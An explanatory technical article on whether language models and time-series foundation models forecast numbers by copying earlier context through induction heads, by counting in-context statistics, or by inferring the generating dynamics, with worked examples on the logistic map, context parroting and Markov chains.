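# Copying versus modeling when language models extrapolate numbers from context

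## How a language model continues a list of numbers

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Given a list of numbers with no title, units or instructions, it will continue the list, often accurately, so people can use it to make forecasts. It is much less clear how the model computes these numbers, and the answer matters to anyone who relies on the forecasts.

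A language model could correctly continue the list 2, 4, 8, 2, 4, 8, 2, 4 with 8 in at least three ways. It could copy, by finding the earlier "2, 4" and repeating the number that followed. It could use a learned prior, which is its general knowledge of number lists from training, since plenty of text has 8 after 2 and 4. Or it could use dynamical inference, which means estimating from the list the process that generates it (double the number, but return to 2 after 8) and applying that process to the latest number.

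All three routes give 8, so we can't tell from the 8 which one the model took. We need other lists to distinguish them. If the list ends in 3 instead, there is no earlier 3 to copy from, while doubling gives 6. A real model may also combine the routes. Chen and Wang (2026) make the general point that conditioning on a series' history does not establish any particular learning mechanism in their review of the field, *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*.

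### Tokens, probabilities and attention

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector of numbers called an embedding. It then uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. To produce text, the software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

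Tokens influence one another through attention. An attention head computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. To update the latest token, with query q, the head compares q with the key k of each token up to and including that one, and gives token j the weight

a(j) = exp(q·k(j)/√d) / Σ exp(q·k(i)/√d),

where d is the length of the key vectors and the sum runs over all those tokens. The head's output is the average of the value vectors under these weights. Three tokens whose scaled comparisons come to 2, 0 and 0 get weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, runs many heads side by side and stacks them in layers, with further processing between the layers.

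Training fixes the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, but the attention weights depend on the input. This lets a network with frozen parameters improve at a task from the prompt alone, which researchers call in-context learning. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one earlier token can copy it. Induction heads do this by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and making the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. Zhang and Gilpin built a forecasting algorithm on a similar idea in *Context parroting* (2025). The attention formula also lets a head spread its weight over many tokens and produce an average (Chen and Wang compare attention to a classical smoothing method), and stacked layers can compute much else.

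### Turning numbers into text

A text model can forecast a series only if the series is written as text. The usual way to do this, called serialization, goes back to *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023). They rescaled the values, kept a fixed number of decimals, dropped the decimal points and put commas between time steps. With two decimals, 0.123, 1.23 and 12.3 become 12, 123 and 1230. They then drew about 20 continuations from the model and took the median at each step as the forecast. Without any further training, the older models GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 70B matched or beat purpose-built forecasting methods on several benchmarks. Gruver and colleagues attributed this partly to the models' bias towards simple and repetitive continuations, so copying was already suspected when the method was introduced.

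GPT-3's tokenizer split the number 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing a single digit could change where the splits fell. Gruver and colleagues avoided this problem by putting spaces between the digits, so that each digit became its own token. The same change made LLaMA-2 perform worse, however, because its tokenizer already separated digits and the spaces were unnecessary.

Current models still differ in how they split numbers into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026), Qwen and the early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight GPT models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that the number 100 takes one token in Llama 3, three in Gemma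 and Qwen, and four in Mistral and Phi, whose tokenizers add a token for a leading space.

Later experiments mostly fix the number of digits. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (Bao, Boullé and colleagues, 2025) maps the smallest value in the data to 150 and the largest to 850, so every value has three digits and takes up a single token in Llama 3. The unused numbers at both ends let the model predict values outside the range it has seen. Rounding to whole numbers limits forecasts to steps of 1/700 of the data's range.

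Giving each number a single token is convenient, but it hides the digits. The network receives 153 and 154 as separate vocabulary entries and can learn only from training that they are neighbours. Dutulescu and colleagues argue that closeness between embeddings is an unreliable guide to closeness between numbers. However, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found that embeddings do hold some information about digits. They trained a transformer of about 300 million parameters on ordinary web text, then fitted a simple classifier to read a number's last digit from its embedding. The classifier scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The embeddings therefore contain learned information about numbers before the model sees the list, and a model that looks for a *similar* earlier value, rather than an identical one, depends on how well training arranged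 them.

### Reading a whole distribution from single digits

Sampling a continuation gives one number per time step. The model's probabilities also show how uncertain the prediction is and whether it is split between two values. When a value spans several tokens, the model gives these probabilities one digit at a time. *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (Liu, Boullé and colleagues, 2024) presents Hierarchy-PDF, a method that combines them into a probability distribution over the full value. *Density Estimation with LLMs* (2024), from the same group, applies the method to two-digit numbers, a case small enough to work through by hand. The probabilities below are invented.

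1. Feed the model a series such as 61, 42, 59, ending in a comma.
2. Read the probabilities of the ten digit tokens, ignore all other tokens, and rescale so the ten sum to one. This gives a coarse histogram with ten bins: 0–9, 10–19 and so on. Say the digit 4 gets 0.5, the digit 5 gets 0.4, and the rest share 0.1.
3. Append a 4 and run the model again. The new probabilities divide up the bin 40–49. If 9 gets 0.6, the probability of 49 is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.
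4. Replace the 4 with a 5 and repeat. If 0 now gets 0.7, the probability of 50 is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.
5. Do the same for the other eight first digits. The result is 100 probabilities, one for each number from 00 to 99.

In this example, most of the probability forms a single peak around 49 and 50, although the two numbers share no digits. Someone who looked only at the first digit would see the probability split between 4 and 5.

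Full resolution on three-digit numbers takes 100 branches per value, or about 100,000 for a series of a thousand values. Liu and colleagues reduce this work by storing the computations that the branches share and refining only the bins near the peak. Models like Llama 3 don't need the branches, because a single reading covers every three-digit value. Both methods require the model's raw probabilities, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from open models.

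### The logistic map

To find out whether a model has recovered the process behind a list, it helps to know the process. Researchers therefore generate lists from dynamical systems. A dynamical system is a state together with a rule for how the state changes over time. The logistic map is among the simplest:

x(t+1) = r x(t) (1 − x(t)).

The logistic map began as a model of population growth. In it, x is the population as a share of the maximum the environment can support, and r is the growth rate. The factor 1 − x slows growth as the population nears that maximum. Liu and colleagues set r = 3.9 when they tested how well LLaMA-2 13B learns such rules from context.

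Starting from 0.5, the next value is 3.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.975. After that comes 3.9 × 0.975 × 0.025, or about 0.095. The first ten values, rounded, are

0.500, 0.975, 0.095, 0.335, 0.869, 0.443, 0.962, 0.142, 0.475, 0.973.

The attractor of a system is the set of states it settles into and keeps moving among. *Visual Analysis of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Boeing, 2016) shows how much the attractor of the logistic map depends on the parameter r. At r = 2.5 the map settles on the single value 0.6. At r = 3.5 it ends up cycling through four values, roughly 0.875, 0.383, 0.827 and 0.501, and a model can then predict every value correctly by copying the one from four steps earlier, without having learned the rule. At r = 3.9 the values stay between about 0.095 and 0.975 but never settle or exactly repeat, so a model that copies can find only near matches.

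A near match earlier in the list eventually stops predicting what comes next, because the map is chaotic at r = 3.9. The rule contains no randomness, but tiny differences in the starting value grow exponentially. Boeing ran the map from 0.5 and from 0.50001, and the two runs look essentially the same for 30 steps but have little in common by the 40th.

The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast two series that start close together separate. *Banded Chaos and Time-Semicrystalline Order* (2026) defines it for the logistic map as the long-run average of ln |r(1 − 2x)| along the series, where |r(1 − 2x)| is the factor by which one step multiplies a small gap. Iterating the map at r = 3.9 gives an average of about 0.5 per step. The Lyapunov time is one divided by the exponent, here about two steps, and is the time a small gap takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

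Boeing's two runs stay close for longer than this rate would suggest because of where they start. The map is flat at x = 0.5, so the first step shrinks the gap from 0.00001 to about 0.0000000004. At a growth rate of 0.5 per step, the gap then takes roughly 39 more steps to reach 0.1, which fits what Boeing saw.

For a language model, the initial error comes from rounding. Writing values with three digits shifts each value on this attractor by up to 0.0006, and an error that size, growing at the same rate, swamps the forecast after about a dozen steps. This would happen even to a forecaster that had the exact rule, so a model's failure far ahead is weak evidence that it missed the rule.

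The state of the logistic map is a single number, so the list shows it in full. The Lorenz system, a simplified model of air circulation, has three interacting quantities, and an experimenter may show the language model only one of them. Several successive values of that quantity can then stand in for the full state, a technique called delay embedding. Liu and colleagues note that a theorem by Takens guarantees that seven values are enough for the Lorenz system.

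### Simple forecasts for comparison

A forecast error means little without a simple forecast to compare it with. The last-value forecast predicts that the next number equals the latest one, and it is hard to beat on a series that changes slowly. The mean forecast predicts the average of all the numbers so far. A seasonal repeat predicts the value from one period ago, such as the value at the same hour yesterday.

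The table continues the ten logistic values above. The "copy" column repeats the values that followed 0.975, the second value in the list and the closest earlier match to 0.973. The "rule" column applies the exact equation, starting from the rounded 0.973.

| Steps ahead | True value | Rule | Copy | Last value | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.104 | 0.102 | 0.095 | 0.973 | 0.577 |
| 2 | 0.363 | 0.359 | 0.335 | 0.973 | 0.577 |
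| 3 | 0.902 | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.973 | 0.577 |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.360 | 0.443 | 0.973 | 0.577 |
| 5 | 0.880 | 0.899 | 0.962 | 0.973 | 0.577 |
| 6 | 0.412 | 0.355 | 0.142 | 0.973 | 0.577 |

One step ahead, copying is off by only 0.009, so a test that scored answers to one decimal place would not separate it from the rule. By the sixth step, copying does worse than the mean. The match happens to lie eight places back, so a seasonal forecast would give the same column if its period were fixed at eight in advance, whereas copying finds the match by searching. The last-value forecast does badly at the first step because the map jumps around so much. This is partly why the map is a good test, since a model cannot score well just by staying near the latest number.

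### Text-trained models and time-series models

Many of the experiments on copying study time-series foundation models rather than language models trained on text. Developers train these models on large collections of numerical series so that they can forecast series they have not seen. Well-known examples are Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai. They have tens to hundreds of millions of parameters, according to *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026), compared with 13 billion for the LLaMA-2 model that Liu and colleagues used.

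Time-series foundation models are strong at plain forecasting. Chen and Wang report results as of July 2026 from GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks. The score divides a model's error by the error of a forecast that simply repeats the last season, so 1 means no improvement over repetition. Chronos-2 scored 0.485 and TimesFM-2.5 scored 0.490, while Auto-ARIMA, a standard statistical method, scored 0.912. On another benchmark, MUSE-Bench, time-series foundation models took the top six places, and *Beyond Numerical Time Series* (2026) concludes that getting language models to write out forecast numbers directly remains difficult.

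A finding about language models may not apply to time-series models, even though both commonly use transformers, because their training differs and so does the prior they learn. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) describes language models as learning relationships among words, contexts and events, and time-series models as learning dynamic structure across numerical series. A language model's training text may have included a published series or an article about how it turned out, while a time-series model may have trained on the series itself.

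The models also differ in their tokens, which determine what attention can compare. The original Chronos sorts scaled values into bins and gives each bin a token, so its tokens are fairly similar to Llama 3's three-digit tokens. TimesFM and Moirai group consecutive values into patches, so each token holds a short stretch of the curve. An attention head that matches a token to an earlier one is matching a digit in Qwen, a value in Chronos and a whole segment in TimesFM. If Chronos turns out to copy, that is a good reason to test Llama 3 for copying, but not enough to conclude that Llama 3 copies too.

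## Copying a matching stretch of the past

Researchers can trace copying more concretely than the other two routes because they have found attention heads in text-trained models that copy, and they can switch those heads off.

### The induction circuit

Suppose a context contains A B somewhere and now ends in A. An induction head raises the probability of B, but it needs help from an earlier layer. The head has to look for a token that came right after an A, and at the start of processing the vector for B holds no trace of A. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains how two layers of attention solve the problem:

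1. In the first layer, a previous-token head makes each token attend to the one just before it and copies information about that neighbour into the token's own vector. The vector for B now also records that an A came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final A sends out a query for tokens that followed an A. The key for B fits the query, so B gets most of the attention weight.
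3. The head passes B's value on to the prediction, which makes B more likely to come next.

The paper's test model had two layers with one attention head each and nothing else between them. This was enough for it to learn to recall which label was paired with an item earlier in the prompt.

Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in 2021, and Olsson and colleagues studied them further in 2022. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, reports that removing the heads from a small model with only attention layers damaged its in-context learning. The heads also appear abruptly during training, just when in-context learning improves sharply. Larger models implement the circuit in more complicated ways, but on the same principle.

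Copying helps a model predict ordinary text because much of that text is repeated. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, found that about 60% of the tokens in a popular training corpus had appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token context. When they gave models a separate output mechanism for copying, the rest of the network relied on fewer induction heads, presumably because the new mechanism did some of the copying instead.

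### Removing induction heads from language models

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) ablated attention heads, switching them off to see what changed. They tested text-trained models from four families (Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma), all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first gave every head an induction score by feeding the model a sequence of 1,000 common tokens twice and measuring how strongly the head attended from each token in the second copy to the token that had followed it in the first. They then ablated the heads with the highest scores and, for comparison, randomly chosen heads from outside the top 300.

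In one experiment, the prompt was a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of a word from the middle of the list. A model that copies should favour the word that followed it in the list. Averaged over 5,000 shuffles, the versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma further trained to follow instructions did favour that word. Mistral gave it a probability of 4.3% with one induction head removed and 1.4% with 100 removed. Removing 100 random heads instead raised the probability to 6.9%, perhaps because some of those heads normally suppress copying.

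Not every model fitted the pattern. Llama gave the next word barely any extra probability even with all its heads intact. In the base version of Gemma, which has no instruction tuning, removing 100 induction heads cut the probability from 7.1% to 0.2%, but removing 100 random heads cut it almost as far, to 0.5%.

These probabilities are small even in intact models, and one repeated word in a jumble is only a weak cue to copy. The second experiment provided a stronger cue. The prompt showed lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact repetition, and the model had to repeat a new list. The intact instruction-tuned Llama produced the correct next letter with probability 0.98. This fell to 0.28 when its 50 strongest induction heads were removed, but only to 0.90 when 50 random heads were removed. For the instruction-tuned Qwen, the probability was 0.00 without the 50 strongest induction heads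 and 1.00 without 50 random heads.

That is good evidence that induction heads cause ordered copying, but the comparison works only when a moderate number of heads are removed. Removing 100 random heads also ruined both models' recall. In the base version of Llama, removing 25 random heads did slightly more harm than removing 25 induction heads. Mistral and Gemma never learned the task reliably, so they could not be compared.

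*From Copying to Composition* (2026) found little sign that Pythia, a family of small open models, falls back on working out the answer when copying fails. Switching off the 16 strongest induction heads lowered accuracy on combinations shown in the prompt from 0.66 to 0.26 in one comparison and from 0.81 to 0.56 in another. Accuracy on combinations not shown in the prompt rose only from 0.03 to 0.07 and from 0.05 to 0.11.

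In-context learning also depends on function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared them with induction heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt performance on tasks taught by a few examples more than removing induction heads did. But the harm from removing induction heads grew with position in the text, so induction heads probably matter more for a list of several hundred numbers than for a short one.

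### The context parroting algorithm

Matching a single token is often not enough to forecast a series, because the same number can have different successors. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models on sequences of random tokens in which the right successor of a token depended on the tokens before it. Some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the right successor. Others, in earlier layers, did not learn this and spread their attention more evenly over the possible successors.

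Copying from longer matches also turned up in time-series foundation models. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, tested such models on 135 chaotic systems and found them competitive with models trained specially for each system, particularly when training data was scarce. Even after the forecasts had lost track of the true series, those of the large models kept the general shape of the attractor. Chronos often managed this by finding a stretch of the context that resembled the latest one and copying what came after. In their next paper, *Context parroting*, they turned the strategy into an algorithm that needs no neural network and no training. It takes a context of L values, a match length D and the number of steps to forecast:

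1. Take the last D values of the context as the query.
2. Compare the query with every earlier run of D consecutive values. Leave out runs that overlap the query itself.
3. Measure each difference by Euclidean distance: square the differences between corresponding values, add them up and take the square root.
4. Pick the run with the smallest distance.
5. Copy everything that followed it, up to the end of the context. If the forecast needs to be longer, repeat the copied stretch.

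If D = 2 and the list is 20, 35, 50, 41, 28, 22, 34, 52, 40, then the query is (52, 40), and there are six earlier pairs to compare it with.

| Earlier pair | Distance from (52, 40) | Next value |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 35 | 32.4 | 50 |
| 35, 50 | 19.7 | 41 |
| 50, 41 | 2.2 | 28 |
| 41, 28 | 16.3 | 22 |
| 28, 22 | 30.0 | 34 |
| 22, 34 | 30.6 | 52 |

The best match is (50, 41). The values after it are 28, 22, 34, 52 and 40, so the algorithm forecasts these for the next five steps. At the sixth step the forecast returns to 28 and the cycle repeats. The algorithm does not adjust for the latest peak being 52 when the matching one was 50. It also cannot forecast a number that is not already in the list.

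An induction head does the same with D = 1 and an exact match, copying one token at a time. Each copied token becomes the new end of the context, and the head can then copy the token that followed it earlier. Repeating this step can reproduce a long passage.

### Why the algorithm matches several values

Suppose the list above ended in 36 instead of 40. With D = 1, the closest earlier value is 35, which rose to 50, so the forecast is 50, even though the series has just dropped from 52 to 36. With D = 2, the query is (52, 36), the best match is still (50, 41), and the forecast is 28.

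The second value helps because a single measurement leaves out part of the system's state, in this case the direction of movement. This is an example of delay embedding, which treats each run of D successive values as a point in D dimensions. For large enough D, these points preserve the essential geometry of the full hidden system. Similar runs then come from similar hidden states, which have similar futures, at least for a while. Context parroting is in effect a search for the nearest neighbour in this D-dimensional space. For the logistic map, D = 1 is enough because one value is the entire state.

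*Context parroting* reports that forecasts stay accurate for about equally long over a wide range of values of D. A small D works slightly better with short contexts, probably because a long run rarely has a good match in a short list, and a larger D works slightly better with long contexts.

Forecasters used this idea long before transformers. Simplex projection, which Sugihara and May published in 1990, finds the D + 1 nearest runs rather than one and averages the values that followed them, giving closer matches more weight. D + 1 is the smallest number of points that can surround another point in D dimensions. For the list ending in 52, 40, simplex projection would average 28, 22 and 41, giving 28 the most weight. It also searches for new neighbours at each step, whereas parroting searches once and then copies.

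### How parroting compares with foundation models

The main benchmark in *Context parroting* uses a standard collection of 135 chaotic systems from fields such as neuroscience, climate science and astrophysics. Each system has three to six interacting quantities. Zhang and Gilpin sampled every system at 30 points per Lyapunov time and drew 20 random starting points from each. Each forecaster received 512 values of one quantity, about 17 Lyapunov times, and predicted the next 300, or 10 Lyapunov times. They compared parroting with six foundation models. Five were transformers (Chronos, its successor Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Time-MoE and Moirai), and the sixth was DynaMix, a recurrent network trained on chaotic and cyclic systems.

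Parroting had the lowest forecast error. It also came closest to the true attractor as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how often the real and forecast series visit each region. Parroting kept its error at an acceptable level for 2.15 Lyapunov times on average, compared with 1.68 for Chronos, 1.07 for TimesFM, 0.92 for Time-MoE and 0.79 for Chronos-Bolt. It needed about a millionth as much computation as Chronos. Chronos was slightly better at reproducing the attractors' fractal dimension, a measure of how intricately they fill space, with a correlation of 0.85 between its estimates and the true values, against 0.80 for parroting.

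Parroting depends heavily on how much history it can search. When the researchers sampled only 10 points per Lyapunov time, the same 512 values covered three times as much history, and the forecasts stayed accurate for 4.70 Lyapunov times instead of 2.15. Zhang and Gilpin also use this dependence to explain why accuracy improves at a regular rate as the context grows. Adding random noise of about 10% to each value shortened the accurate part of the forecast from 2.17 to 1.04 Lyapunov times, though parroting still outperformed the four foundation models in that test.

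Four further tests used more complicated systems: a simulated turbulent flow, electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings of heartbeats, 28 connected electronic circuits and 23 simulated oscillators that influence one another. The table gives the results from the published version of *Context parroting*. Each cell lists parroting's score first and the best foundation model's score second. Lower scores are better.

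| System | Mean absolute error, 50 steps | Mean squared error, 50 steps | KL divergence from true attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulence | 0.403 / 0.382 (Moirai) | 0.322 / 0.278 (Moirai, Time-MoE) | 0.028 / 0.005 (DynaMix) |
| ECG | 0.624 / 0.684 (Moirai) | 0.916 / 0.851 (Moirai) | 0.065 / 0.099 (DynaMix) |
| Circuits | 0.083 / 0.111 (Chronos) | 0.012 / 0.024 (Chronos) | 0.572 / 0.383 (TimesFM) |
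| Oscillators | 0.004 / 0.004 (Moirai) | 0.001 / 0.001 (Moirai) | 0.001 / 0.010 (Moirai) |

Parroting wins five of the twelve comparisons, ties two and loses five, including all three on turbulence. Many of the gaps are small relative to the variation between trials. On turbulence, for example, the absolute errors of parroting and Moirai differ by 0.021, while each has a standard deviation of about 0.2. Parroting's greatest strength is its consistency, as it is the only method in the top three on every system and every measure. On the ECG recordings it wins on absolute error but loses on squared error, which penalises large misses more. A copied heartbeat that is slightly too early or too late would produce large misses.

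Zhang and Gilpin write that a foundation model that cannot beat parroting has arguably failed to learn the physics of the system. This seems a fair minimum standard, but a model can lose to a copying algorithm without itself copying. The evidence that Chronos copies is that its forecasts visibly retrace earlier stretches of the context. Even Chronos does more than copy, though. It beats parroting when the context is short, which Zhang and Gilpin attribute partly to its skill at continuing a local trend. It may also be able to adapt the length of the match to each series, while the parroting algorithm uses a fixed length, D.

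### Why Chronos copies and other models flatten out

Most of the losing models fail differently, with forecasts that swing less and less and soon settle near the average of the series. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) traced the difference to how developers build and train the models. They mainly compared Chronos and Chronos-Bolt, which have the same underlying transformer and similar sizes and training data.

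Chronos is trained, like a language model, to give the correct token a high probability. If the next value could be either very high or very low, it can put probability on both and then draw one of them. TimesFM is trained to minimise squared error, so its best prediction is the mean of the possible outcomes, even if the series never takes that value. Chronos-Bolt's training similarly favours the median.

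Yu and colleagues showed this with a series that jumped between 0 and 1. When the jumps were regular, all three models forecast them about equally well. When the jumps were random, TimesFM's forecasts drifted towards the mean and Chronos-Bolt's towards the median, while Chronos kept forecasting 0 or 1.

The choice of tokens also affects how well a model copies. Chronos represents neighbouring values more distinctly than Chronos-Bolt does, and its attention concentrates on the most relevant part of the context. Yu and colleagues argue that this makes it better at parroting but worse at combining information from across the context. Copying can also reproduce outliers, and Chronos sometimes forecast one when the context contained them.

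Newer models have not solved the problem. In *Noise Titration* (2026), Chronos-2 was generally the best of the foundation models, but a forecaster called FERN beat them all by a factor of ten to a hundred on chaotic series. The foundation models tended to collapse to the mean in long forecasts. FERN's lead was considerably smaller on series without chaos, where the recent past is a good guide and copying works well. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) found that Chronos-2 made reasonable short-term forecasts of chaos but lost the shape of the attractor in long ones.

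### Can a copied forecast be chaotic?

Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025), who introduced DynaMix in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, object to copying mainly because a forecast made by copying eventually repeats itself, whereas a chaotic series never does. In their test on the Lorenz system, Chronos settled into a cycle. They estimated the largest Lyapunov exponent, which should be positive for chaos and close to zero for a cycle, at 0.02 for Chronos's forecast and 0.96 for DynaMix's. The true value was 0.87.

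*Context parroting* acknowledges that a parroted forecast is periodic and that an endless cycle has a Lyapunov exponent of zero, but argues that any real estimate comes from a finite stretch. A copied stretch of a chaotic series diverges from nearby trajectories just as the original did, so the estimated exponent can be positive. The estimate approaches the true value as the context gets longer, because the algorithm has more to copy before it repeats. In examples from four systems with contexts of 2,000 values, parroting reproduced the mix of fast and slow oscillations better than DynaMix or Chronos.

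In the same paper's longest forecasts, each method predicted the next 9,488 values from 512. Parroting's estimates of fractal dimension had a correlation of 0.72 with the true values, compared with 0.52 for DynaMix and 0.12 for Chronos, which had scored far higher on 300-step forecasts. DynaMix did better on the largest Lyapunov exponent, the quantity in dispute, with a correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.34 for parroting, but neither tracked it closely.

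The DynaMix group has since made its objection into a theorem. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, reduced DynaMix to a single line:

next state = c′ + α (z − c).

Here z is the current state of the forecast, c is the point of the context nearest to it, and c′ is the point that followed c. The number α controls how the gap between the forecast and the context point it follows changes at each step. With α = 0 the gap disappears, so the next forecast point is exactly c′ and the formula becomes context parroting. Hemmer and colleagues prove that every such forecast enters a cycle after finitely many steps, so parroting can never generate chaos. With α slightly above 1, the gap grows a little at each step until another point of the context is closer. The forecast then follows the stretch from that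 point, and it can be chaotic and never repeat.

They fitted α to 54 chaotic systems in two ways. Minimising the error one step ahead gave values mostly below 1, where forecasts settle into cycles or fixed points. Choosing α to match the long-run attractor gave a median of about 1.01. The Lyapunov exponents of those forecasts correlated with the true ones at about 0.90, compared with 0.18 for the one-step fit. A forecaster can therefore take nearly everything from the context and still produce chaos, as long as it does not copy exactly.

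The theorem and the finite-time reply are compatible, and which one matters depends on the length of the forecast. Until the copied stretch runs out, a parroted forecast is a segment of a real chaotic series. In the 300-step benchmark, the copy runs out before the end whenever the match lies in the last 300 of the 512 values, which would happen more than half the time if matches were equally likely everywhere. By then, though, most forecasts have long since diverged from the true series. In a 10,000-step forecast from 2,000 values, the copied stretch has to repeat at least five times, so the objection applies in full. Exact copying also fails when a system starts somewhere that the context never visited, because the forecast immediately jumps back to the recorded path. Hemmer and Durstewitz show that DynaMix handles some of these cases.

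### From time-series models to language models

The parroting benchmark included no language models trained on text. *Context parroting* extends its conclusion to them by analogy. It argues that training on text produces induction heads, which copy, and that several of them together could do something like parroting on a list of numbers. This might explain why models trained on text can forecast at all.

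Much of the analogy holds. The ablations by Bajaj and colleagues show that text-trained models copy in order, largely because of induction heads. Some heads use more than one earlier token. Language models also use separate tokens and are trained to predict the probability of each, two features that Yu and colleagues connect with copying in Chronos.

The weak point in explaining parroting by induction heads is the matching, because parroting accepts (50, 41) as a match for (52, 40), while a basic induction head looks for the same token again. Bajaj and colleagues tested words and letters, which do recur exactly. A chaotic series contains mostly near matches, which an induction head could use only if the model represents nearby numbers in similar ways. Splitting numbers into digits makes matching harder, because 499 shares two digits with 199 and none with 500. Matching five three-digit values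 would also mean matching 20 tokens, counting the commas. The rounded values of a periodic series repeat exactly, so an ordinary induction head could continue it.

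## Counting and smoothing what followed similar values

In a noisy series, the same value is followed by different values on different occasions, so copying one earlier match repeats only one of several outcomes. In-context statistics instead counts or smooths over everything that followed similar values in the context. The result can be a set of probabilities or an average that appears nowhere in the list. This method still doesn't recover the rule behind the series, because it estimates only from observed successors and has none to use when the context contains no similar values.

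### A transition matrix by hand

The simplest process to count is a Markov chain, which moves among a set of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Its transition matrix has a row for each current state and a column for each possible next state, and every row sums to one. Suppose the states are dry (D) and wet (W) days, and the record is

D D W D D D W W D D W D.

It contains 11 transitions.

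| Today | Next day D | Next day W | Estimated probability of D | Estimated probability of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | 3 | 5/9 ≈ 0.56 | 4/9 ≈ 0.44 |
| W | 3 | 1 | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 | 2/6 ≈ 0.33 |

The estimates use the formula (count + 1)/(N + k), where N is the number of transitions out of the current state and k is the number of states. This is the best estimate if every possible row of probabilities is considered equally likely at the start. Adding 1 also gives transitions that have not happened yet a nonzero probability.

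The record ends in D. The most recent earlier D was followed by W, so copying from it would predict W with certainty. The counts in the table make D slightly more likely. A cruder count that ignored today's weather would give D a probability of 0.67, because 8 of the 12 days were dry. Language researchers call the cruder count a unigram estimate and the one in the table a bigram estimate.

### Attention heads that count

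*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman et al., 2024) trained small two-layer transformers from scratch on Markov chains, mostly with two or three states. Each training sequence came from a new random transition matrix, so the transformers had to estimate the transition probabilities from the context. By the end of training, their predictions were close to the best possible.

The network did this with the same two-layer circuit that copies, but the second-layer head spread its attention over every token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. In the weather record, seven tokens followed an earlier D, four of them D and three W. If the head weights these tokens equally, it outputs 4/7 D and 3/7 W, which is the bigram estimate without the 1 added to each count. Edelman and colleagues named this a statistical induction head.

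The networks first gave every state the same probability, then relied on unigram counts for a long time, and then switched quickly to bigram counts. When the training chains made unigram counts uninformative, the networks reached the bigram solution much faster, so the unigram solution probably delayed it. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of the sudden switch. They show mathematically that with softmax attention the circuit's previous-token head should appear abruptly once there is enough training data. In their simplified network, it appeared abruptly at about 300 training sequences.

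One token of context is often too little to predict the next. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, trained an eight-layer transformer on strings from randomly generated automata, machines that emit letters as they move between hidden states. One head attended to all the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the last two letters. The researchers call such heads n-gram heads, after n-gram models, which predict each token from the n − 1 before it. Adding fixed n-gram heads to a 340-million-parameter language model trained on ordinary text lowered its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 16.96 to 15.82. Counting what followed longer matches evidently helps with real text, and a model of that size had not learned to do enough of it on its own.

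### When exact matches run out

Longer matches are rarer. The weather record ends in W D, a pair that occurred twice before and was followed by a dry day both times. Exact counting on pairs would therefore assign a dry day a probability of 1 from only two observations.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) proved that the induction circuit can avoid this by giving partial matches some weight. In the simplest version, an earlier context that agrees with the current one in m places gets weight exp(βm), where β sets how strict the matching is. The table applies this to the weather record, with β chosen so that each matching place triples the weight.

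| Earlier pair | Agrees with W D on | Weight | Times D followed | Times W followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W D | both days | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| D D | the later day | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| W W | the earlier day | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| D W | neither | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The weighted counts come to 26 for D and 10 for W, so the forecast is 0.72 dry and 0.28 wet. A very large β restores exact counting, and with β = 0 the context has no effect. The circuit can also imitate the "+1" in the earlier formula. Many models use a special token at the start of every text, and a head that always gives this token some attention adds the same small amount to every outcome.

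D'Angelo and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers on chains with five symbols, where each symbol depended on the previous two. The attention patterns matched the theory, including in a standard transformer. In one version of the task, contexts with the same latest symbol tended to have similar successors, and the networks trained on it learned to weight matches on that symbol more heavily.

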